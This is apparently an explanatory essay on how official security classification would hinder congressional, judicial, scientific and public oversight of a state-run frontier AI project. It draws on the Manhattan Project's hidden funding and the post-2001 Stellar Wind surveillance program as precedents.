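# Security classification as a barrier to oversight of a government AI project

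## What a government AI project would be, and how official secrecy works

A government AI project is a state-owned or state-directed effort to build the most capable AI systems, either in the state's own laboratories or through companies it controls. It would produce frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now build those models. Since 2024, several writers and one official commission have predicted that the government will take charge of this work or urged it to do so. They usually compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs.

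A government that did so would probably classify much of the work. Information becomes classified when an authorized official rules that its disclosure would damage national security. After that, only people with a security clearance may see it. This rule is meant to keep out foreign spies, but it also shuts out most of the people who check what governments do: legislators, judges, independent scientists and voters. How well they could still check a secret AI project depends first on the project's form and on how secrecy rules work.

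### What people have proposed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a government AI project to a wide audience in June 2024. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or beats people at every kind of mental work. He expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He called his main claim descriptive, though most of the chapter argues that only the government could run such a project safely. He has a financial interest in his broader forecast, since he heads a $1.5 billion hedge fund (Fortune, 2025).

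Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, endorsed the idea. The first of ten key recommendations in its annual report, the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. The recommendation doesn't mention secrecy or who would supervise the program. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said that it would have to run through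 contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

The phrase "Manhattan Project" covers very different arrangements. The journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026) demands outright public ownership. Aschenbrenner thought literal nationalization possible but unnecessary. He pictured something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture in which the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge. Others reject any move toward government control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both ownership and central control, and Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) contends that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

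No public evidence shows that a US government AI project exists as of December 2026. The closest thing in the public record is a $46.0 billion request for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" in the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The request is for computing infrastructure, though the name suggests state-built AI. It describes government-owned supercomputers in hardened data centers, with commercial capacity for surges, to serve the military and the intelligence agencies. The models would come from "the top American frontier AI labs" through a platform called GenAI.mil. The *Department of War* chapter of the President's budget also mentions infrastructure and GenAI.mil, but no frontier model built by the government.

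The money was also far from certain when the department asked for it, because the arsenal depends on a $350 billion package that the department assumed Congress would pass later in a separate bill. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports a different figure, a spending plan of $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027. The larger sum covers several years, which may explain the gap. According to the same article, the data centers would meet the standard for a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a sealed, guarded building where officials handle the most closely held intelligence. A government with such data centers would have a place to train a secret model, but it would still need the researchers, the methods and a decision to begin.

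### The security case for secrecy

The argument for secrecy starts from the fact that a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied. Someone who copies the weights has the model and needs only computers to run it, whereas someone who steals a bomber's blueprints still has to build the bomber. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compared such a theft to the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

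Training methods are harder to guard than weights because people carry them in their heads. They are also worth stealing. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND by Asher Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), better methods halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who learns the methods gets the same gain without having to develop them. The study lists 44 ways they can leak, including casual conversation, conference talks and screens visible to visitors. Experts consulted for the study rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level, so better computer security alone would not close them.

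The study's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the two highest of the study's five security levels, this requires isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these steps may be impossible without government help. Aschenbrenner went further, citing an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights if it made doing so its first priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft below ten percent.

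Safety, as well as military advantage, is a reason to keep a model's weights secure. An overseer's rules for a model bind only those who hold it lawfully. A thief can strip out the safeguards, and a country that has just lost its lead will be tempted to skip its own tests to regain it.

The severity of the threat is a matter of judgment. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading US laboratory. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calls it "entirely possible" that China is stealing model weights. Aschenbrenner's description of laboratories with hardly any internal controls dates from 2024, two and a half years ago, and may no longer be accurate.

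Even at its strongest, the case for secrecy covers only the weights, the training methods and the details of the defenses. It gives much less reason to hide that a project exists, what it costs, which laws it operates under or who is in charge. A defender of wider secrecy can reply that a rival might learn from any of these facts how far along the project is and speed up its own work. That is plausible for some test results but much less so for a budget total. Compartmentalization is a separate problem, because if security requires that almost nobody inside the project knows the whole of it, an overseer will struggle to find anyone who can describe it in full.

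### How information becomes secret

Most US rules on classification come from executive orders, and Presidents trace their power to issue them to the Constitution. President Obama issued Executive Order 13526 in 2009, and it was in force when Elizabeth Goitein gave her testimony to a Senate committee, *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* (2023). Goitein directs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that campaigns against excessive secrecy.

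Under that order, classification begins with an official who holds "original classification authority". This authority belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads whom the President designates, and officials to whom they delegate it. The official must find that the information belongs to the government, was produced by or for it, or is under its control; that it falls into one of eight listed subject areas, including scientific and technological matters relating to national security; and that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage that the official can identify or describe. Because the order covers information produced for the government, the government can classify what a contractor makes for it, so an AI project run through private companies could be just as secret as one in a government laboratory.

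Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it is expected to cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage".

Once an official has classified information, anyone with a clearance who restates it in a new document must mark that document too, a step called derivative classification. If a senior official ruled that a project's training methods were Secret, every engineer's memo that described them would become Secret as well. According to Goitein, the government made a little over 50,000 original classification decisions and nearly 50 million derivative ones in fiscal 2017, the last year with public figures when she testified. That is close to a thousand derivative decisions for each original one.

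A security clearance alone does not give someone access to classified information. Under the need-to-know rule, the holder of the information must also decide that the person asking requires it for official work. Executive Order 13526 defines need-to-know as a determination made "within the executive branch". When an overseer asks for information, the officials under scrutiny therefore decide what the overseer needs to see.

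The government further restricts access to some work through special access programs, each with its own list of approved people. Under the order, only a handful of senior officials and anyone else the President authorizes can create one. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary access rules are insufficient to protect it, unless a statute requires the program. The programs multiplied despite these limits. In 2011 the Pentagon's list of their code names ran to 300 pages, according to Goitein, and James Clapper, who served as Director of National Intelligence, remarked that only God could see them all.

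Section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the defense secretary to report each year on the Pentagon's special access programs to the committees that authorize and fund the military, and to notify those committees before starting a new one. The secretary may leave particular information out if including it would harm national security, and then only the chair and senior minority member of each committee receive it. Officials call a program handled this way a waived program. The law therefore lets the Pentagon keep most of the legislators who vote on the defense budget from knowing what they are funding.

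The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Unlike ordinary classified information, it doesn't need an official's decision to become secret, and it stays secret until the government removes it from the category. Because the category covers only nuclear matters, an AI project would have to rely on the ordinary classification system unless Congress passed a similar law for AI.

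### Why officials classify too much

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and requires them to leave it unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. Official reviews have found for seventy years that officials classify too much. A Defense Department committee warned in 1956 that overclassification had "reached serious proportions". In 1970 a task force of the department's science advisers concluded that the government could usefully cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent, a finding relevant to AI research. Commissions in 1985, 1994, 1997 and 2004 made similar complaints, as Goitein recounts, and governments adopted almost none of their recommendations.

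Nobody has measured how much classification is unnecessary. A senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush put it at half, while an official of Reagan's National Security Council thought that only a tenth of classification was legitimate. These guesses are too far apart to prove much about the true share, but they carry weight because they come from people who had run the system and had no obvious motive to disparage it.

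Some of the cases are comic, such as a wartime Navy report on shark attacks that stayed classified until 1958. Others bear directly on oversight. In a 1947 memo, an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to withhold and mark secret any documents on radiation experiments with human subjects that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr. to discredit him and classified the wiretaps as Top Secret. In 2019, after hearing concerns about President Trump's call with the President of Ukraine, a White House lawyer had the transcript moved to a highly classified server to limit who could read it.

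Goitein attributes the pattern to wide discretion and lopsided incentives. An official who fails to protect something that later proves sensitive faces harsh penalties. She found nobody who had ever suffered serious consequences for classifying information unnecessarily, and agencies have no way to identify those who do. Nobody has decades of experience judging which details of a training run would help a rival, so an official in an AI project would face the same choice with less guidance and, if cautious, would tend to classify.

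Eventual declassification is a weak remedy for secrecy. Since 1995, executive orders have provided for "automatic" declassification after 25 years, but several agencies may each insist on reviewing a document first, and the backlog is growing. Even if the rule worked as written, 25 years is a very long time in a field where methods improve as fast as the RAND study found.

### The four overseers

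Oversight means that someone outside a program can learn what it does, judge it and cause it to change. A senator who is told about a program but must keep it secret, and cannot consult anyone who understands it, can do only the first. Four groups outside a government AI project could oversee it, and secrecy hinders each at a different point.

To oversee a government AI project, legislators need information, staff and control of its funding. Control of funding is the strongest check on a program, which cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Multi-year funding weakens this check by giving Congress fewer occasions to ask how the money was spent. Few legislators could judge a safety evaluation without help, so they depend on aides who know the subject, and those aides need security clearances and admission to the program.

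Courts cannot open an inquiry on their own. Someone has to sue, and under the US Constitution that person must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. The person also needs evidence. If a secret AI system wrongly singled out a citizen for investigation, that citizen might never learn that the system existed, and could not prove its role without records that the government holds.

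Outside safety researchers need access to the models and freedom to publish. They have to run a model to find out whether it deceives its operators or can help with a cyberattack, and they cannot do that from outside a secure facility. The government could give a few of them security clearances and let them advise the project. But other scientists could not repeat their tests or dispute their conclusions, and if the project ignored a warning, the cleared researchers could not lawfully take that warning to the press.

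The public needs less information than the other overseers, but it may be the easiest to keep uninformed. Voters and journalists can ask whether the state should be building a model without knowing how it works, as long as they know the project exists. If the secret is shallow, outsiders know that something is being withheld, as when a government admits to a weapons program but withholds the designs. They can still argue about the program, demand hearings and vote. If the secret is deep, outsiders do not suspect that the program exists, so they cannot challenge it. This also weakens the other overseers, since legislators often act because constituents are angry and lawsuits often begin with a news report.

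### What Congress has a right to hear

The National Security Act requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that are anticipated. But for most activities, agencies must inform the committees with due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Agencies have interpreted that phrase as allowing them to withhold detail.

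Covert action has its own procedure. The statute defines it as activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government means to keep its role hidden. The President must approve each covert action in a written finding and report it to both congressional intelligence committees, normally before the action begins. If the President determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" require it, the report may go only to the Gang of Eight: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. They have usually attended such briefings without staff. Since 2010, the President has had to give written reasons for the restriction and, within 180 days, either open the finding to all committee members or explain to the Gang of Eight in writing why it remains restricted.

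An AI project fits these categories badly. Training a model domestically is not covert action, so the eight-member exception would not apply by its terms, though it could apply once an agency used the model in a hidden operation abroad. Whether the training counted as an intelligence activity would depend on which agency ran it and for what purpose. If the Department of War ran it as a special access program, the reports would go to the defense committees, or only to their leaders under a waiver. The choice of agency is largely the President's, and it would largely determine which members of Congress learned of the project.

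## The Manhattan Project and the Congress that paid for it

When the US Army took over building the atomic bomb in 1942, no law required the President to tell any committee of Congress about a secret weapons program. The Constitution did require Congress to appropriate the money. On December 28, 1942, President Roosevelt approved full-scale construction, which eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress supplied all of the money, but for most of the war the War Department told only seven of the 531 members what it was for.

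### Hiding the money

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, at first used money Congress had already given the War Department for other purposes. Peter Pry's *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (2010), a history written for a Pentagon agency, quotes his explanation that plans changed too quickly for regular budgeting. Most of the money came from two accounts, one for the Army's engineers and one called "Expediting Production". For fiscal 1945 and 1946 Groves needed new appropriations, and the department hid those requests inside larger ones. By the end of 1946 the project had received about $2.3 billion and spent $2.191 billion of it.

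This arrangement satisfied the Constitution, but a broad account for "production" told legislators almost nothing about what they were buying.

Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in the defense program, led the first inquiry that threatened the project's secrecy. In June 1943 the committee began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was about to build its plutonium works. Groves had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it, according to *Harry Truman*, a page from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). In a transcript of their telephone call, posted online as *Truman* (2005), Stimson described himself as one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about the plant, a claim Truman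 had no way to check and did not try to. It was a considerable exaggeration, since the group that set uranium policy had five members, according to Atomic Archive, and hundreds of scientists knew what they were working toward.

### Seven briefings and an angry congressman

By early 1944 the project needed more money than the War Department could find in its existing accounts. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. In June they briefed the Senate's two party leaders and the senior member from each party on the military appropriations subcommittee.

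At the House briefing, Stimson went through past spending, future needs and the construction schedule, Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into war plans, and Bush described the science and the likely power of the weapon. The three leaders approved immediately. According to Groves's later account, they also agreed that Rayburn would learn in advance where the project's money was in the appropriations bill, and that he and the other two would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items.

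Pry uses these meetings to rebut what he calls the myth that Congress played no part in the project. He is right that the leaders consented and that the project depended on them. But the meetings are a weaker example of oversight, because the leaders had no staff with them and no independent scientist to consult, and their main job afterward was to stop colleagues from asking questions. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars without saying why, and that the committee asked whether a billion would be enough. The story may be embellished, but it fits the procedure Groves described.

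More than seven members knew that something was going on. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), written to Stimson on February 25, reports that he and Marshall had told a House appropriations subcommittee in closed session that a secret project explained some very large requests. Members had also heard from their constituents. The project employed 120,000 people and had trouble recruiting more, and rumors of waste and expensive housing had spread. The legislators who handled the military budget knew more than most of the country, but they could find out nothing official about the project's nature.

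One of them, Albert Engel of Michigan, had demanded to inspect the project a year earlier, but Patterson had talked him out of it. In February 1945 Patterson asked another subcommittee for permission to move more money into the "Expediting Production" account. He told its members that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, but declined to answer several other questions. They raised no objection. Engel then threatened to demand an investigation. The day before writing the memo, Patterson met Engel and two colleagues, told them that he himself did not know the nature of the project, and reproached Engel for having dictated a letter about it to a stenographer.

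Engel had some leverage because the House was due to debate the funding bill that Wednesday. Patterson therefore advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would "satisfy" him for the time being. Patterson also suggested letting congressional leaders choose a small, discreet group to tour the main sites. Before the war ended, five House members visited Oak Ridge, the secret city in Tennessee where the project enriched uranium.

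Engel came closer than any other wartime legislator to forcing the executive to give in, using a vote and the threat of a public row. But the breakdown of road and housing costs that Patterson proposed to give him would only have helped him judge whether money was being wasted. He could not have used it to decide whether the country should be building the weapon or to learn how it meant to use it.

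Historians have had access to most of this story for decades through Groves's own 1962 account and the archives. In January 2024, a *New York Times* reporter presented the funding as a little-known secret. *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) reports that the historian Barton Bernstein complained that the reporter had made errors and claimed discoveries that were not new.

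Roosevelt told Truman nothing about the project while Truman was vice president, although the previous vice president, Henry Wallace, had belonged to the uranium policy group. Access depended on Roosevelt's preference rather than on the office. Truman became president when Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945, and received his full briefing within two weeks. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The first one fell on Hiroshima less than four months after Truman took office, so the one elected official who could have stopped it had little time to learn about it.

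### Compartments and dissent

Inside the project, Groves relied on compartmentalization. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history, describes how the Army applied the need-to-know rule to almost everything. The Army divided blueprints so that nobody could see the purpose of a plant, and told managers to split raw material orders among several suppliers.

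Some scientists thought compartmentalization did serious damage. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months because related facts were kept in different parts of the project. Szilard disliked the system intensely, and nobody can test his figure. But Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, also worried that the rules on exchanges between the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories were too strict, and the physicist Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful elsewhere.

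Compartmentalization also limited dissent. Most workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so they could not object to it. Those who knew could lawfully raise their doubts only with other insiders, which in practice meant sending their objections up through the Army.

In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. They urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, and to demonstrate it first in an uninhabited place before representatives of many countries. Martin and Halina note in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the report anticipated much of what followed, including an arms race and a loss of American moral authority. Franck took the report to Washington, where Stimson's office told him the secretary was away, and he left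 it with an aide. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it. Within days a panel of four leading project scientists, including the Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilard tried again in July with a petition to Truman that seventy Chicago scientists signed. They asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral question even then. They warned that the country that set the precedent might bear responsibility for "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", a line that Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* quotes. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller declined to circulate the petition after speaking to Oppenheimer. The Chicago copy went through official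 channels to Groves, who held it until August 1 and then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was abroad and almost certainly never saw it. When Szilard asked to publish it after the war, the Army marked it secret.

Truman might well have rejected both documents, since his advisers had already considered a demonstration. But the scientists' arguments had to go through officials committed to the program. The scientists could not lawfully take them to Engel, who was looking for exactly this kind of inside information and did not know the arguments existed.

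### What the Soviet Union learned

While the War Department was putting off Engel, Soviet intelligence was collecting the bomb's designs. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, American agents discovered as early as February 1943 that information was reaching the Soviet Union from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. That was a year before the Speaker of the House was briefed and more than two years before Truman was. By April 1944 a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information from the Chicago laboratory. The most valuable spying was at Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the Army sergeant David Greenglass passed on details of the bomb. Counterintelligence officers learned nothing of the Los Alamos spying until after the war, and Fuchs remained free until early 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949.

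The project thus kept its secret from Congress better than from the Soviet Union. It did keep the secret from Germany and Japan, since its officers found no evidence of spying by either. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that the project also had more than 1,500 leak investigations, most of them into careless talk. In one case, agents traced a mention of uranium 235 in Southern church sermons to a Bible college pamphlet.

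Compartments limit what a spy in an outlying factory can learn, but they failed at Los Alamos because a spy at the laboratory where the design came together could see most of what mattered. Groves also relaxed security whenever it slowed the work. In July 1943 he ordered clearance for Oppenheimer, whose Communist associations had alarmed his security officers, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves was probably right, but he made exceptions only for people who could speed up the bomb, not for those who might question it. Keeping legislators out gave no protection against the spies already inside. None of the seven legislators who were briefed is known to have leaked. They were a small group of trusted party leaders, so their discretion does not prove that a full committee would have kept quiet, but it weakens the argument that telling Congress would have been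 reckless.

### The plutonium injections

Secrecy also concealed a wrong from its victims. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the project and its civilian successor injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco. They wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium, to set safe limits for the workers who handled it. The first patient, Ebb Cade, was a construction worker recovering from a car crash. The doctors did not tell him what they were injecting, and even the word "plutonium" was secret at the time. With at most one exception, the other patients had no real chance to refuse either.

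The doctors had no right to use patients without their consent, even though they expected no immediate harm and had a reasonable purpose. Because the work was secret, no patient, relative or court could object. The secrecy also outlasted any military reason for it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had inherited the program, ordered staff in a 1947 memo to hide papers on human experiments. Partial accounts appeared in the 1970s and 1980s without the patients' names. In 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of them in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. A committee appointed by President Clinton published a full investigation in 1995, by which time nearly all of the eighteen patients had died.

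Legislators who asked about radiation could not rely on the answers they received. Kaplan (2023), in *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project*, writes that declassified documents show Groves misled Congress and the public about radiation's effects, first out of ignorance, then in denial and finally by deliberate deception. The documents became public 78 years after the bombings.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

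After the war, Congress refused to keep funding a program it could not examine. In October 1945 the Truman administration proposed a commission to run atomic energy. At the House hearing, Representative Charles Clason asked Groves whether the bill would leave Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations". Groves said it would. The Senate set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, which questioned the project's scientists and wrote a different bill.

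That bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It moved the program to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, made nuclear information secret from the moment it was created, and established the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, the same wording the National Security Act now uses for the intelligence committees. Because the commission had to report on its own initiative, members did not have to guess what to ask for.

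The committee had far more power than the seven wartime leaders. It had permanent, cleared staff who could learn the subject, and it could send bills to the floor of both chambers, which no other joint committee could do. An agency that lost an argument in the House could not try again in the Senate, because the same eighteen people handled the matter for both. The committee exercised real oversight inside a very strict system of secrecy.

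Critics charged that the committee nevertheless became an advocate for the program it supervised. The tendency was visible even before the committee existed. In December 1945, when the Navy told McMahon that it would test a bomb against ships, he urged it to start planning for atomic war at sea without waiting for the results. He could also be skeptical of the services, and wanted a board of scientists at the test so that nobody could accuse the Navy of skewing the data. In later years the committee pressed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and civilian nuclear power, often ahead of the administration. Pry presents this kind of enthusiasm as evidence of how much Congress contributed.

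The enthusiasm of the members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy mattered more because most of Congress had no access to the committee's closed hearings and could not challenge its claims about weapons. Legislators who had spent years mastering atomic energy also had good reasons to want more of it, since their influence grew with the program. By the 1970s opponents of nuclear power were objecting that the same institutions promoted reactors and judged their safety. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into separate bodies for regulation and development, and in 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its work among ordinary committees.

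### Was the wartime secrecy justified and temporary?

There is a good case for keeping the project secret at first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, Allied leaders could not know how far Germany had progressed, and a leak might have pushed Hitler into a crash program. Pry adds that legislators trusted Stimson personally and that Congress regained its ordinary powers within months of the war's end. The Smyth Report, an official account of the project's science, appeared on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

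The case for secrecy is strongest for the bomb's design and purpose in 1943, and it weakens after that. Germany turned out to have been far from a working weapon, and its surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for haste. Japan was still fighting, and the Army wanted surprise, so some secrecy remained defensible. But the Franck Report and Szilard's petition stalled during this period, and a few cleared legislators could have read both without revealing anything to Japan.

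The Manhattan Project's methods of secrecy outlasted the secret of the bomb's existence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress set the pattern for later secret programs. The historian Garry Wills makes a broader claim, tracing the growth of presidential power to the bomb. *Bomb Power* (2010), the Federation's review of his book of the same name, finds his thesis not always clear or consistent. The narrower claim about secret programs is easier to support, because waived special access programs are still disclosed to only a small group of legislators, not much larger than the one Stimson briefed.

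### Where the analogy to AI fails

The Energy Department itself has called for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race, in a social media post reported by Common Dreams. In 2019, Martin and Halina listed five objections to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project: the basic physics of the bomb was settled before the project began; the technical problem was narrow and well defined; the flight of refugees from Europe had concentrated the experts in one country; the spending was unprecedented; and fear of Nazi Germany motivated the participants.

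Two of these objections have become weaker. Martin and Halina thought no AI program was close to the project's cost, which they put at about $30 billion in current dollars, but the Department of War has since requested $46.0 billion for AI computing alone. Although researchers still cannot fully explain how AI models work, companies now have methods that reliably produce more capable ones.

The Manhattan Project had a well-defined problem to solve, so everyone at the first atomic test in July 1945 knew that it had succeeded. AI has no agreed endpoint, so a legislature could fund a secret AI project for years without being able to tell whether it had achieved its aim or whether it should stop.

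Expertise in AI is also more widely spread than expertise in the bomb was. In 1943 nearly everyone in America who understood the bomb worked on it or kept silent. AI researchers work in many companies, universities and countries, and millions of people use the products. A government could hide its best model, but it could not easily hide that such models exist, and outside experts could still ask informed questions. In this respect an AI project would probably be easier to oversee than the Manhattan Project was.

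In other ways, overseeing an AI project would be harder. The government could not use an atomic bomb without the world noticing, and then it had to explain where the bomb came from. It could use an AI system for surveillance or planning for years without the public finding out. Wartime secrecy also had a limit, because the war was going to end. Competition with China over AI has no comparable endpoint, so officials who promised to tell Congress everything once the danger passed could keep postponing the disclosure.

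## Warrantless surveillance after 2001: a program hidden from its overseers

By 2001 the United States had overseers it had lacked during the Manhattan Project. The House and Senate intelligence committees had a legal right to information and their own staff with security clearances. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had an inspector general to investigate it from within. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government also needed an order from a special court of federal judges to wiretap people inside the United States for intelligence purposes.

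After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush started a surveillance program code-named Stellar Wind. It bypassed the court, and most committee members were not told about it. The war on terrorism had no agreed end after which officials would have to explain their actions. The government did not acknowledge one large part of the program until June 2013, after a leak.

### The order and the opinion behind it

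Bush signed the first authorization on October 4, 2001. It let the NSA intercept, without a court order, international calls and emails that the agency linked to terrorism. It also let the NSA collect metadata in bulk, which included records of who called or emailed whom and when, but not what they said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, wrote in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) that the President renewed his authorization every 30 to 45 days.

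The frequent renewals were a weaker check than they appear, because everyone involved worked for the President. Before each renewal, intelligence officials assessed the terrorist threat and the attorney general certified that the program was lawful. The officials who prepared the assessments, which they called "scary memos", knew their purpose was to justify renewal.

John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, made the legal case for the program alone. The executive branch treats that office's opinions as binding. While Yoo worked there, the White House gave no other lawyer in the office access to the program, not even his superior. He finished his first formal opinion on it on November 2, 2001, and the surveillance had already begun by then, as Leopold (2009) noted. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the President's power to gather intelligence in wartime.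 When NSA's own lawyers asked to read the opinion, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, David Addington, refused, so they had to advise the agency on the program without knowing why the Justice Department thought it was legal.

After Yoo left in 2003, two other Justice Department lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, read his work and found serious gaps. He had not discussed the Supreme Court's leading case on presidents who defy Congress, or a clause in FISA that allows warrantless wiretaps for only 15 days after a declaration of war. That clause suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. Yoo had also not accurately described everything the NSA was doing. A competent opponent in open court would have raised these points quickly, but because the program was secret, they went unaddressed for about two years.

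A secret legal opinion can change what a law means in practice without changing its text, so legislators who might want to amend the law do not know they have a reason to. A government AI project would raise many unsettled legal questions, such as whether an agency may train a model on private messages it has already collected. One lawyer with a security clearance could settle these questions for the whole executive branch, and nobody outside it would know the answers.

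### Who was told

NSA director Michael Hayden first spoke with Congress at the start of October 2001, according to a timeline by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, based on a leaked NSA inspector general's report. He briefed the two leading members of the House intelligence committee, then telephoned their Senate counterparts. He told them about steps he had taken on his own authority before Bush signed the order. Cheney began briefing the same four legislators on the President's program on October 25, three weeks after it started.

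For more than four years the White House told only a few legislators about Stellar Wind, mostly party leaders and the heads of the intelligence committees. The statute permits such narrow briefings for covert action abroad, but Stellar Wind collected intelligence inside the United States. In January 2006 the Congressional Research Service concluded that restricting the briefings this way appeared inconsistent with the law. A president could stretch the exception in the same way to limit briefings on the training of an AI model.

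The surveillance court learned of the program partly by accident. A Justice Department official who handled FISA applications noticed odd, unexplained wording in one and pressed for the court to be informed. The administration told the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, in January 2002 and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in May. It let her read but not keep a letter from Yoo defending the program. The other judges heard nothing official until January 2006. Lamberth and Kollar-Kotelly tried to keep information from the program out of applications for ordinary warrants, but the administration did not ask either of them to rule on whether the program was legal.

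The NSA's inspector general learned of the program in August 2002, ten months after it began. His office exists to catch unlawful conduct inside the agency, and he had no public audience to leak to, so it is hard to see how excluding him improved security.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia became the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003. On July 17 he attended a briefing on the program, which was his first, according to Talking Points Memo. He could not discuss it with his staff or with other senators, including those on his own committee. He wrote to Cheney that day by hand because he could not give the letter to a typist.

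Rockefeller wrote that the program raised "profound oversight issues" (Media Matters, 2006). He was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult anyone who was, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate much less endorse these activities". emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010) points out that he also compared the program to Total Information Awareness, a data-mining project that the Senate was then defunding. Senators could defund that project, a Pentagon plan to search vast collections of records for terrorists, because they knew it existed.

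Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. The journalist James Risen, whom EFF quotes, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

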